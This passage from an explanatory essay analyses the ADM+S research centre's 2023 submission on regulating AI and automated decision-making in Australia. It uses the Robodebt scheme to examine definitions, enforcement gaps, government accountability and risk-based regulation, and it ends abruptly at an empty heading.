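# The ADM+S submissions to Australia's consultations on safe and responsible AI, 2023 and 2024

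## The centre, the 2023 consultation and the case for regulating automated decisions

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) is an Australian research centre that studies what happens when organisations automate all or part of a decision. The Australian Research Council, a federal body that supports university research, funds the centre. It began work in mid-2020 and links nine universities and more than 80 researchers in the humanities, the social sciences and technology. They work mainly on news and media, social services, health and transport.

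In 2023 and 2024 the centre responded when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public how Australia should regulate artificial intelligence. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) submitted the first response, *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, on 4 August 2023. Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney Law School, led the work and consolidated the contributions of 27 other researchers. On the first page they caution that some contributors and members of the centre may not agree with every comment or recommendation.

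### The discussion paper

The department released its discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", on 1 June 2023, together with a scientific report on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Husic, then the minister for industry and science, said in the media release *Safe and responsible AI* that Australia already had some safeguards and should consider whether they were "fit for purpose". According to *Mind the Gap*, by the law firm Cornwalls, the department asked 20 questions and wanted to find gaps in existing governance and possible ways to fill them. It first set a deadline of 26 July but took submissions until 4 August.

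Another law firm, Mallesons, used *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia* to tell its clients which choice mattered most to them. Australia could pass a law dedicated to AI, or it could rely on privacy, consumer, copyright and corporations law, improved where necessary. The department also asked whether to ban some uses outright.

For everything short of a ban, the paper suggested a risk-based approach, in which the more harm a system could do, the more its makers and users must do before and while they run it. The paper had three levels of risk. A spam filter would need little more than a basic self-assessment, while a surgical robot would need an impact assessment reviewed by outside experts. The advantage, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), is that low-risk uses can operate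 freely while the rules concentrate on the dangerous ones. Submitters broadly agreed with the principle but disagreed about how to carry it out.

A scheme like this needs a defined scope before anyone can sort what falls within it. The department's first question was about definitions, and the centre used its answer to dispute that scope.

### What counts as automated decision-making

The centre prefers the term automated decision-making, or ADM. Weatherall and colleagues define it as technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers" and name five kinds of system that qualify.

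- Some systems make the final decision: the software itself cancels a payment.
- Some make an interim assessment on the way to a final decision, such as a finding that an applicant's rent is above a threshold.
- Some recommend a decision, which an officer then accepts or rejects.
- Some guide an officer through the relevant facts, legislation or policy.
- Some automate part of the fact-finding, for instance by pulling an applicant's earnings from another agency's records.

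The system can use anything from fixed rules written by a programmer to machine learning, in which software derives patterns from data. It still counts as automated decision-making even if an officer signs every letter.

The centre drew on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets obligations for Canadian federal departments. The directive took effect in April 2019 and is the source of the phrase about assisting or replacing judgement, as the law firm Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) shows. Most of the centre's wording would also have been familiar to Australian public servants. The five-part list closely resembles a distinction in a guide for Australian agencies by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government. The guide separates systems that make a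 decision, recommend one, or guide an official through facts, legislation and policy.

### Robodebt

The centre's main exhibit was Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme that recovered supposed overpayments from people who were receiving, or had once received, social security. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it from 2015 to late 2019. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, reported on it on 7 July 2023, four weeks before the centre sent in its submission. Holmes described the mechanism in an overview that *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. It worked like this:

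1. DHS obtained from the tax office the income that a person's employers had reported for a financial year.
2. A program compared this figure with the earnings the person had declared to DHS. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the person and required an explanation online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Often this was the whole year, so that each fortnight received one 26th.
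4. Where the averaged amount was more than the person could earn in a fortnight before the benefit began to shrink, the program inferred an overpayment and DHS raised a debt, to which it could add a 10 per cent penalty.
5. DHS then collected, through deductions from current benefits, repayment plans, debt collectors or the person's tax refund.

The error was in the third step. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depends on what they actually earn in each fortnight, because the payment is meant to support people in the weeks when they have little or nothing. An annual total does not show which weeks those were. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission, pointed out on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that the assumption of stable earnings does not suit people without standard full-time hours, or students, whose academic year does not match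 the tax year.

An example with invented figures shows the size of the error. A student has no job for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $500 in each. She then leaves the benefit and works for the other 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, so her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight. She earned and reported no income while on the benefit, so she was owed the full $500 each fortnight and has no debt.

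Averaging assigns her an income of $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. That is $700 over the threshold, which cuts the benefit by $350. Over 13 fortnights the program calculates an overpayment of $4,550, and the penalty brings the bill to $5,005. The entire debt results from counting wages she earned while off the benefit as income in fortnights when she was on it.

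People could avoid averaging by producing payslips, if they still had them. But DHS asked about income from up to five years earlier, and had told recipients on its website to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses. Other people logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without any warning that DHS would then average it.

Robodebt reached its scale by removing compliance officers from most reviews. In earlier years, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, checking with the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt's designers planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without an officer. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017, according to DHS's figures, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system, had debts based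 on averaging.

The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court declared in the *Amato* case that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

### The argument against a scope limited to AI

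The mechanism above compares two numbers and does a division, none of which is artificial intelligence. Weatherall and colleagues called the technology "basic and many decades old, and definitely not AI". The royal commission described a rigid "system of business rules", in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A law on high-risk AI would not have covered robodebt, the largest failure of automation in Australian government.

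The centre therefore argued first that regulation should attach to activities, behaviours, decisions or outcomes, and as a rule not to a technology, particularly one that takes many forms and changes quickly. It gave three reasons why a risk-based regime only for AI would work badly. First, firms would have a reason to avoid systems that the law defines as AI, so that the duties don't apply to them. Second, firms that did use such systems would have a reason to argue that they "aren't AI". The centre said experience with the AI Assurance Framework in New South Wales already suggested this. Third, similar harms from simpler systems would escape regulation or come under other laws, and a business whose product mixes learned and fixed components would have to work out which law governs which part.

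The third reason is the most important. If one lender scores applicants with machine learning and another uses a points table from the 1990s, and both turn down the same person on the same bad grounds, it is hard to see why only the first should have had to test its system. The submission notes that rules-based systems can reproduce the bias in their underlying statistics just as AI can. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023), by researchers in Melbourne, makes a related point. It traces Robodebt's design to a political culture that saw welfare recipients as potential cheats, an influence that did not depend on training data.

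The evidence for the other two reasons is thinner. The submission names no firm that gave up AI to avoid a rule, and it mentions New South Wales only in passing. As with any legal boundary, companies could also try to avoid a law on automated decisions, for example by claiming that their software only informs staff. The centre's definition partly addresses this by including systems that only recommend or guide.

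Limiting regulation to AI is also a problem because what counts as AI changes. The department had defined AI partly by its "human-defined objectives". Weatherall and colleagues were unsure whether this wording would cover AI agents that set their own sub-goals or systems that modify their objectives.

### How much Robodebt proves

A law limited to AI would not have covered Robodebt. It is unclear whether a law on automated decisions would have stopped the scheme, because it was already unlawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct,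 one by intentionally misleading colleagues in another department while they prepared that proposal, and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people.

Such facts can be used to blame people rather than the technology, as Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher in Adelaide, did when the royal commission reported. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023), he agreed that the scheme involved no AI and said that automation "magnifies" the impact of decisions, "but they remain human decisions".

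That is true, but magnification is a good reason to regulate. An officer who misjudges one file harms one person, and the next officer may notice, whereas an automated system can repeat the error across many files. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that wherever government automates decisions it should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Officials had left income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, and the debt notices did not explain how DHS had calculated its figures. A duty to publish the business rules might not have prevented the scheme, but it would have given outsiders the averaging formula in 2015, instead of leaving them to reconstruct it from wrong debts. The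 commission's recommendations apply to automation of any kind, so the commission and the centre agreed on this point.

### Too narrow and too wide

The centre's preferred scope also has a gap. In a footnote, Weatherall and colleagues concede that generative AI shows ADM "does not comprehensively cover all AI-based activities that can impact human beings", though they still think it likely to be a better basis for regulation than AI alone. The gap is larger than the footnote suggests. The new problems they list elsewhere in the submission include synthetic images of child abuse, false political content and chatbots that lonely people become attached to. A fake video of a politician doesn't make a decision about anyone, and a companion chatbot doesn't assist an official's judgement. ADM as a category therefore cannot cover these cases, but the broader principle that law should follow activities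 and outcomes can, through rules on harmful content or unfair dealing with consumers.

The submission also treats technology as relevant. It asks the department to define "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. It also observes that an AI system, unlike Robodebt and other rule-based systems, may treat one case in a hundred differently with no obvious rationale. Repeated testing for rare, erratic outputs makes sense for such a system but would be a waste of time for a fixed calculation such as Robodebt's division of income by 26. A sensible law would therefore use the activity to determine who is covered, with some of their obligations depending on the technology.

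The opposite complaint is that the term ADM covers too much. Read literally, technology that automates part of the fact-finding includes a database search, a spreadsheet that adds up wages and an online form that rejects an impossible date of birth. Canada has dealt with this by adding conditions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI, but only in administrative decisions, which directly affect a client's rights, interests or privileges. A separate explainer from the Government of Canada (2024) adds that the system must be in use by a department, in live operation and developed after 1 April 2020. The date condition exempts older systems, and would also have excluded a Canadian equivalent of Robodebt built in 2015.

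A risk-based approach provides a second filter, since a harmless spreadsheet within scope would attract few or no duties. Somebody still has to assess each tool, which is a real burden for a large organisation with thousands of small ones. The Canadian solution is also easier for government than for business, because public lawyers already know how to apply the category of "administrative decision". A law for banks, insurers and employers would need to define which decisions matter enough to regulate, and the centre's definition of ADM does not do this.

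## The 2023 submission on gaps in the law, enforcement and government use

The centre argued that any regime, however wide its scope, depends on what happens to firms that ignore it. Under a risk-based approach, firms are expected to identify the harms their systems could do and reduce them. For this to work, Weatherall and colleagues wrote, "there must be some kind of 'or what'". They meant a law against the harm itself and a credible threat of enforcement, and they thought Australia was short of both.

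If the law only requires a lender to assess its scoring software for bias, the cheapest way to comply is to write a document that finds little wrong. But a careless assessment may cost the lender more than a careful one if rejected applicants can sue for discrimination with some chance of winning.

The centre mainly compared Australia with Europe. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft in 2023, would add to existing data protection law, which gave Europeans stronger rights over their personal data than Australians had. The centre feared that Australia would copy the AI rules without the data protection law that supported them.

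The argument is a little too strong. A regulator could fine firms for missing or sloppy assessments even without a separate law on the harm, and some firms will fix the problems they find to protect their reputation. The submission has no data on how firms respond to fines or reputational pressure. Still, to judge whether an assessment is sloppy, a regulator needs to know which harms it should have covered, and the obvious source for that is the law on discrimination, privacy or safety.

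### Gaps in the law

Weatherall and colleagues drew up a table of the laws that automation strains. Most of its entries are questions.

The 2023 submission raised three questions about administrative law, which governs how officials use public power: whether an automated system can make a "decision"; if so, who the decision-maker is; and how anyone could challenge a whole system instead of one result.

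Breaches of discrimination law are hard to detect when each customer sees a different price or advertisement, which then disappears, because nobody can easily compare how a firm treats two groups. The centre asked whether firms should have a positive duty to use only non-discriminatory systems. It also noted that the statutes do not protect some people, such as those whose only disadvantage is being poor. A model that marks down applicants from cheap suburbs might therefore be legal.

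Negligence is even harder to establish. A person who sues must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, but the developer of a foundation model usually has no contract with the people affected by an app built on it, and may not know that the app exists. Yet the developer may be the only one who can fix the fault. The centre thought that consumer guarantees would probably apply to the app's provider but not to the model's developer. It suggested that parliament could set duties for each firm in the supply chain, or widen the legal meaning of "manufacturer".

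The centre called these comments preliminary, and they do not show that a court would reject such claims. Some of the gaps may only be questions that no court has yet decided. A court can decide them only if somebody brings a case, which the centre thought was unusually difficult in Australia.

### Why breaches go unpunished

In 2023 Australia had no federal human rights act and no general bill of rights in its constitution, though Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory had their own human rights statutes. Lawyers had found other ways to sue, as in the Robodebt class action and the actions against the telecommunications company Optus over lost customer data, so Weatherall and colleagues did not conclude that Australians had no rights. But most people don't have the specialist lawyers or the patience that such cases require.

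Where federal law gave people rights, in privacy and discrimination, it sent complaints through a regulator. Privacy complaints generally had to go first to the organisation concerned and then to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The OAIC could decline to investigate if it saw no reasonable likelihood of a settlement. The Privacy Act gave no direct right to sue. Discrimination complaints went to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which, by the centre's account, could not start its own cases or litigate in the public interest.

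Both bodies settle most complaints by mediation. Mediation may suit the person who complained, but it sets no precedent for later complaints and leaves the system that caused the problem in use.

Relying on individual complaints works worst for small harms spread over many people. In a hypothetical case, an insurer's pricing software wrongly adds $40 to the premiums of 100,000 customers. The insurer gains $4 million, and if 200 customers complain and get refunds, it gives back only $8,000. Testing that would have caught the error costs $200,000, so the insurer makes more money by not testing. A regulator may also dismiss a $40 complaint as too small to matter.

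Harm can also be hard to prove. The outputs of some AI systems vary, so a system can pass every test and then produce one harmful answer that nobody can reproduce. The person harmed may be unable to show that it happened. According to Weatherall and colleagues, firms know this, and it weakens their incentive to deal with rare or scattered harms.

Parliament has since closed part of the gap. Since June 2025 people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless, which excludes ordinary carelessness. In August 2026 the government published a further draft bill. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), from the Attorney-General's portfolio, lists the bill's main measures, including a "fair and reasonable" test for companies that use personal information and a right to have large platforms erase it. These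 measures would strengthen the rules on conduct, but the announcement has less on enforcement, apart from a promise to make the regulator more efficient.

### More ways to sue

The centre wanted to keep the regulators, because they can see patterns across complaints and investigate without waiting for a complaint. It also wanted class actions, individual rights to sue, and wider standing (the right to bring a case), so that competitors or advocacy groups could sue over a harmful system even if it had not harmed them. Australian environmental law already lets conservation groups challenge some government decisions in this way. Class actions also already existed, as the Robodebt case shows, so the larger change would be to give people legal claims they could bring together.

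Weatherall and colleagues answered the likely business objection that this invites a flood of lawsuits by arguing that litigation "will always be hard, and expensive, and likely rare", and that the mere possibility of it can change how firms behave. Suppose the insurer's customers could sue together for the full $4 million, and that the chance of anyone bringing such a case and winning is only one in ten. The expected cost of the error is then $400,000, twice the price of testing, so the insurer has a reason to test even though it would pay nothing for nine such errors in ten. But someone has to notice the extra $40, so rights to sue are worth much less without transparency.

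In a footnote, the centre went further and suggested that a firm that failed to assess or reduce a risk properly could owe damages to people its system then harmed. Those people would normally have to prove that the failure caused the harm, which outsiders can rarely do. The law could instead presume that it did, unless the firm showed that the harm would have happened anyway. The centre suggested that in some cases the firm perhaps should not be allowed to rebut the presumption at all. This is hard to defend for errors that no reasonable assessment would have found. No version of the proposal helps people who cannot prove that the error occurred. A duty on the firm to keep records of its system's outputs would probably help them more.

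### Why government should go first

The department had asked whether the public and private sectors need different rules, and the centre said they do. A government decision can bind a person who has no other provider to turn to, so officials already have stricter legal duties. They need legal authority for what they do, must act fairly and must sometimes give reasons, whereas a shop that refuses a customer generally doesn't have to explain why. The centre wanted some of the public-sector rules to apply to private companies that run monopolies, deliver essential services or work for the government.

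The submission also described government as a good place to start. Rules for agencies are less likely to hold back innovation, and they protect people in areas they can't opt out of, such as tax and benefits. Agencies can write standards into their contracts and adjust them quickly, without going to court. Since government is a large buyer of AI, its standards might spread to suppliers' other customers.

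The submission does not show that this spread happens. The idea of enforcement without courts also fits poorly with Robodebt, which continued until a case reached the Federal Court. Weatherall and colleagues themselves complained that federal policies required automated systems to be lawful and safe, but no clear mechanism ensured that they were. They called this lack of accountability the most critical problem in government use, and identified four specific gaps.

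### Can a computer make a decision?

For decades, federal social security law has allowed computers to make decisions. A typical provision treats the output of an approved program as the decision of the department's secretary, its most senior official. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where no such provision applied, the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion.

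Pintarich owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a letter with a lump sum that appeared to settle both, and he paid it. The office later said it had never agreed to waive the interest. An officer had typed details into a system that generated letters from a template, and had not checked the result. The Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter contained no decision. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind as well as to express it, and nobody had reached one. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law had to adapt to automated systems.

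The ruling let the agency disown a computer-generated statement it had made to a taxpayer. It may also make automated results harder to challenge, because a court that can review only "decisions" might find nothing to review. The centre said the case had complicated matters even where legislation permits computers to make decisions. This seems doubtful, since such legislation supplies what the majority found missing.

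Federal drafting practice now tries to avoid the problem. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, advises agencies in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under legislation. The office also advises that the law must name a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The note is guidance, not law, and older systems may not meet it.

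A drawback of express authority is that parliament can use it to automate judgement as well as arithmetic. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including the exercise of discretion. In iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. The OPC's guidance notes that Senate committees check for, among other things, systems that apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should decide on their merits.

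### Reviewing the system and not just the case

Australians can ask for a review of a decision about themselves. If a faulty formula produced it, the reviewer can correct that decision, but the formula can keep producing other faulty ones. The centre wanted ways to challenge the process itself, with access to the system's design where appropriate.

A recent case in aged care fits this description closely. In November 2025 the government made it mandatory to use a tool that converts information collected by human assessors into a level of funding. iTnews reported that some people whose health had got worse asked for a new assessment and received a lower classification, which the assessors could not override. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, but the individual reviews did not fix the tool. The Ombudsman also began an investigation. According to Kate Chaney MP's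 *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), only pressure from the Senate brought a change, which applies only to aged care and to results that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney is an independent and a critic of the government on this issue.

The Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider one legal framework for automation in all its services. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records a consultation on this from November 2024 to January 2025, which received more than 40 submissions. In July 2026 the government named the framework as one of its AI safety priorities and made the Attorney-General responsible for developing it. The framework was still in development when Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override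 high-risk ones, and give people a right to quick review.

### Profiling before the decision

Many government systems only inform officials' choices about whom to investigate or help. They score tax returns for likely fraud, visa applicants for risk, or jobseekers for their chance of long-term unemployment. The centre called such tools "upstream". A person selected for an audit because of a biased score has no decision to appeal against, and probably doesn't know that the score exists.

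As a contrast, the submission cites SyRI, a Dutch system that linked data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. According to the submission, the Dutch tools turned out to be biased, and it took the "EU's Human Rights Act" to establish this. The European Union has no such act. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague applied the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, largely because outsiders could not see or check how the system worked. It did not find SyRI biased, but it could not rule out the risk of bias because the state had not disclosed the risk model.

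The actual judgment supports the centre's argument better than the centre's account of it does. The claimants did not have to prove bias, which would have been nearly impossible without access to the model, and the court counted the secrecy against the state. Civil society groups brought the case, and the centre wanted Australian groups to be able to do the same. But the claimants relied on an enforceable right to private life, which had no equivalent in Australian federal law.

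A duty that starts on 10 December 2026 may lead to disclosure of some upstream tools. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) explains that federal agencies and most larger businesses will have to disclose certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It covers fixed rules as well as AI, much as the centre had proposed. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. A program that recommends refusing a benefit would very likely qualify. It is less certain whether the duty covers a score that only moves a file up the queue for investigation,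 and the OAIC was still asking for views on the wording in May.

### Registers and trade secrets

The centre had found that senior officials often had a limited idea of how much their own services automated. It proposed public registers of automated systems, so that agencies could learn from each other and outsiders would know what to ask about.

In *O'Brien v Secretary, Department of Communities and Justice* (2022), a New South Wales tribunal case, a person sought information about an algorithm that, by the centre's account, had denied them social housing benefits. Weatherall and colleagues say the request was refused because a contractor, rather than the agency, held the information and because it contained trade secrets. The centre accepted that trade secrets deserve some protection, but proposed that laws or purchasing contracts oblige suppliers in advance to disclose essential information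 to regulators, independent experts or the public.

Federal agencies still disclose too little about their automated decisions. In October 2025 the OAIC checked what 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions had published under freedom of information law. Only four disclosed that they did so. Two more probably automated decisions without disclosing it there, and the reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 did. The OAIC recommended that agencies list the decisions they automate, with examples, and include every type of system from simple calculators to machine learning.

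The last point matters because the main policy for agencies is about AI. Since September 2024, the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees federal technology, has required most agencies to name officials accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. Such a statement would not have covered a program like Robodebt's, because that program was not AI.

The Privacy Act duty covers simpler programs but requires little detail. An organisation must state what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make. It does not have to tell the individual concerned, answer questions about the program or let anyone contest the result. Since July 2026, Western Australia's law has required the state's public bodies to notify people, explain the automation on request and allow them to ask for human intervention. A benefit recipient can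 learn from a federal privacy policy that a computer was involved, but this is of little use unless they already suspect a mistake.

### A body with power over other agencies

The centre wanted "some central function across government" to bring all this together. This function would lead on problems that cross sectors (such as data quality and accountability in supply chains), set a long-term strategy, organise public discussion and education, and advise regulators on technical questions. The centre conceded that this would be difficult.

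The centre advised against relying only on an ombudsman or an advisory body. An ombudsman mostly reacts to complaints, and an advisory body can recommend changes but cannot make them. Either can give the appearance of action. The centre still saw a role for both. To change how agencies behave, however, it wanted a body attached to a powerful ministry, with a broad mandate to supervise automated systems across the public sector.

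Robodebt supports the first half of this, since the Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and an official misled him. It supports the second half less well. Ministers wanted the savings that Robodebt promised, and a supervisor inside a powerful ministry answers to the same government. The submission does not discuss how such a body would stay independent. Pairing a supervisor who can stop a project with an outside auditor whom ministers cannot direct would be more likely to work.

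The Attorney-General's Department has taken on part of the work. Under the OPC guidance, agencies must consult the department, which has a section devoted to the subject, before they ask for a law that authorises automated decisions. This gives it influence over new legislation, but not the power to supervise systems already in use. In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator, but according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) its task is to keep the AI industry in check, which differs from supervising a benefits agency.

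## The 2023 submission on risk-based regulation

Weatherall and colleagues gave the department's risk-based approach "qualified support". They saw three benefits. Firms would look for harms while designing a system, instead of waiting for someone to sue. This would push them towards safer designs. Firms would also have to keep monitoring their systems after release and deal with new risks. Lawyers call this ex ante regulation, meaning before the harm, as opposed to ex post, or after it. The centre thought AI needed ex ante regulation because a faulty system can hurt many people before the first case reaches a judge.

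The submission's main condition was that firms face consequences when they fail to act. It also called for firms to assess each system in its social setting, with advice from the people affected, and to consider the supply chain and environmental costs. It raised the question of whether Australia also needed baseline standards. The European draft required good data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity as well as risk management, but the department had taken up only some of these requirements.

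### Two uses of risk in European law

The centre pointed out that the EU AI Act uses the idea of risk in two ways. Legislators use it to sort applications of AI into unacceptable (and therefore banned), high, limited and minimal risk. Firms with a high-risk system then have to manage risk themselves, by identifying possible harms, reducing them and deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable. A company that sells software for sorting job applications has no say in its risk level, because employment is on the high-risk list, but it has a lot of say in how it manages the risk.

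Weatherall and colleagues commented on the draft that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk rules still don't apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Europe therefore has no evidence yet on whether its high-risk rules reduce harm.

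### Who decides the level

A list written by legislators is predictable but crude. Risk depends on the kind of harm, how severe and likely it is, who suffers it, and when, and a broad category ignores most of these factors. The centre gave the example of exam software. A program that assigns grades is high-risk, but not every program that helps to process results is, and heavy duties on all of them could deter small firms and cautious public bodies. Lists also need interpretation, and the European Commission issued draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk only in May 2026, according to IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator.

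The department seemed to prefer that organisations rate the risk of their own systems. Organisations know their systems best, but they also pay to meet the duties that come with a high rating, so they have a reason to rate the risk too low. Reset Tech Australia, a digital policy group, gave the same warning in its own submission.

The centre suggested a middle course in which regulations would name certain uses as higher risk by default, but an organisation could claim a lower level if it wrote an assessment justifying that level and kept the assessment for a later audit or dispute. The law could also require a description of the system, its risk level and the reasons for that level, endorsed by a named person in the organisation. Public bodies might have to publish these descriptions in a register.

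The final EU Act has a similar mechanism. A provider whose system has a use on the list can still decide that it poses no significant risk, but must document the assessment and register the system in a public database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement (text reproduced in Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*). The legislators kept it but shortened the form. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that the old form required a short summary of why the system was not high-risk, and the 2026 amendment deleted this item. The authorities can still request the full assessment.

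The summary was the useful part for outsiders, who can now see that a company has claimed an exemption but not why. The centre mentioned publication only for "at least some systems". That seems too cautious for government systems, because unpublished assessments usually become public only after harm has occurred.

### Three levels and their anomalies

The department described low-risk systems as having "minor impacts that are limited, reversible or brief". It described medium-risk systems as having high impacts that were ongoing and difficult to reverse, and high-risk systems as having very high impacts that were systemic, irreversible or perpetual. According to Mallesons' summary of the paper, low-risk systems needed a general explanation and user training, and medium-risk systems needed a comprehensive self-assessment.

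Weatherall and colleagues asked which risk level covers a severe but brief harm, and feared that it would count as low. Read strictly, the definitions give it no level, because it isn't minor enough to be low or ongoing, as medium requires. They also thought it odd to call a high impact that is hard to reverse "medium", particularly where Europe would classify the same system as high-risk. They suggested Canada's four levels as a better model.

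The department's examples had a similar problem. One low-risk example was a chatbot that directs customers to services. The law firm Sidley pointed out in *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) that such a chatbot could be high-risk for some services.

### A wrongly stopped benefit

The centre's best example was a person who loses a social security payment. The agency can restore the money, but by then the person may have lost their home. The example, with some invented details added, shows how the designs differ.

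A program wrongly records that a tenant has moved in with a partner and stops the benefit that pays her rent. She appeals, and the agency restores the payment with arrears eight weeks later, but by then her landlord has evicted her.

The agency rates its own program under the department's three levels. If it considers only the payment, the harm is brief and reversible, so the program is low-risk. If it considers the tenancy, the harm is hard to reverse, so the program is at least medium-risk. The agency chooses which harm to consider but doesn't bear the consequences of the eviction.

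With a fixed list of high-risk uses, the agency could not choose how to classify the program. Europe's list includes essential services, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes, so the program would be high-risk from the start. But this holds only if the program counts as AI, and one with fixed rules like Robodebt's might not. The agency would also still judge for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

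Under the centre's middle course, the program starts as high-risk, but the agency can argue for a lower level because it repays people. An official must sign that argument. If the agency publishes the argument, a tenants' union can reply that landlords won't wait eight weeks for rent.

All three designs are based on the assumption that the agency will stop payments automatically. According to Weatherall and colleagues, the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that risk regulation tends to accept a use of AI almost as given and then concentrates on reducing the harm, with too little attention to whether the promised benefits are real or how to increase them.

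The centre proposed a public-interest balancing test as an alternative to risk assessment, mainly for government. Officials already apply this kind of test under freedom of information law, where they weigh the reasons for releasing a document against the reasons for withholding it. For an automated system, they would record how much weight they gave to each benefit and each risk. Legislation could list factors they must consider and others they must ignore.

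Suppose the program stops 10,000 payments a year, 200 of them wrongly, and ten of those 200 people lose their homes. Stopping payments immediately saves $1 million a year more than writing to people first and waiting for a reply. In a risk assessment, officials would look for ways to reduce the 200 errors. Under the balancing test, an official would also have to either state in writing that saving $1 million justifies ten evictions, a saving of $100,000 per eviction, or decide to write to people before stopping their payments.

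I find Kaminski's criticism convincing for cases like this one, where the cheapest protection is a different process and not a better program.

The test has weaknesses too. Savings are easier to count than evictions, and the test depends on honest records. The officials who left income averaging out of the Robodebt proposal could also have left it out of a balancing exercise.

### Risk or rights first

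Some harms arguably don't belong on a risk scale. Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy group, wanted human rights at the centre of AI regulation and a federal human rights charter to support them. Its position, as Floreani (2023) summarised it in *Submission*, was that some uses should be "no-go zones", including real-time facial recognition that searches for a match among many people, and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023) also asked for a category of unacceptable risk.

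Digital Rights Watch and the centre both supported a risk-based approach, though Digital Rights Watch thought the department's version too unsophisticated to work, and the centre wanted stronger rights and remedies. They differed mainly on bans. The centre named no technology to prohibit. It called for a public conversation with the groups affected about new capacities, such as inferring people's mental states.

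The tenant would benefit more from a right to a hearing before the agency stops her rent money than from any risk level, because the right would apply however the agency rated its program. But such a right doesn't specify what a developer should test, and the tenant would need a lawyer to enforce it. The two approaches can be combined if rights set a minimum that no saving can outweigh, and risk levels determine how much further work a system needs. The centre's position allows for this, but a public conversation with no deadline is a weak answer to the question of what to ban. Europe has legislated, and since 2 December 2026 its Act has prohibited AI systems made to generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

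### People who are offline

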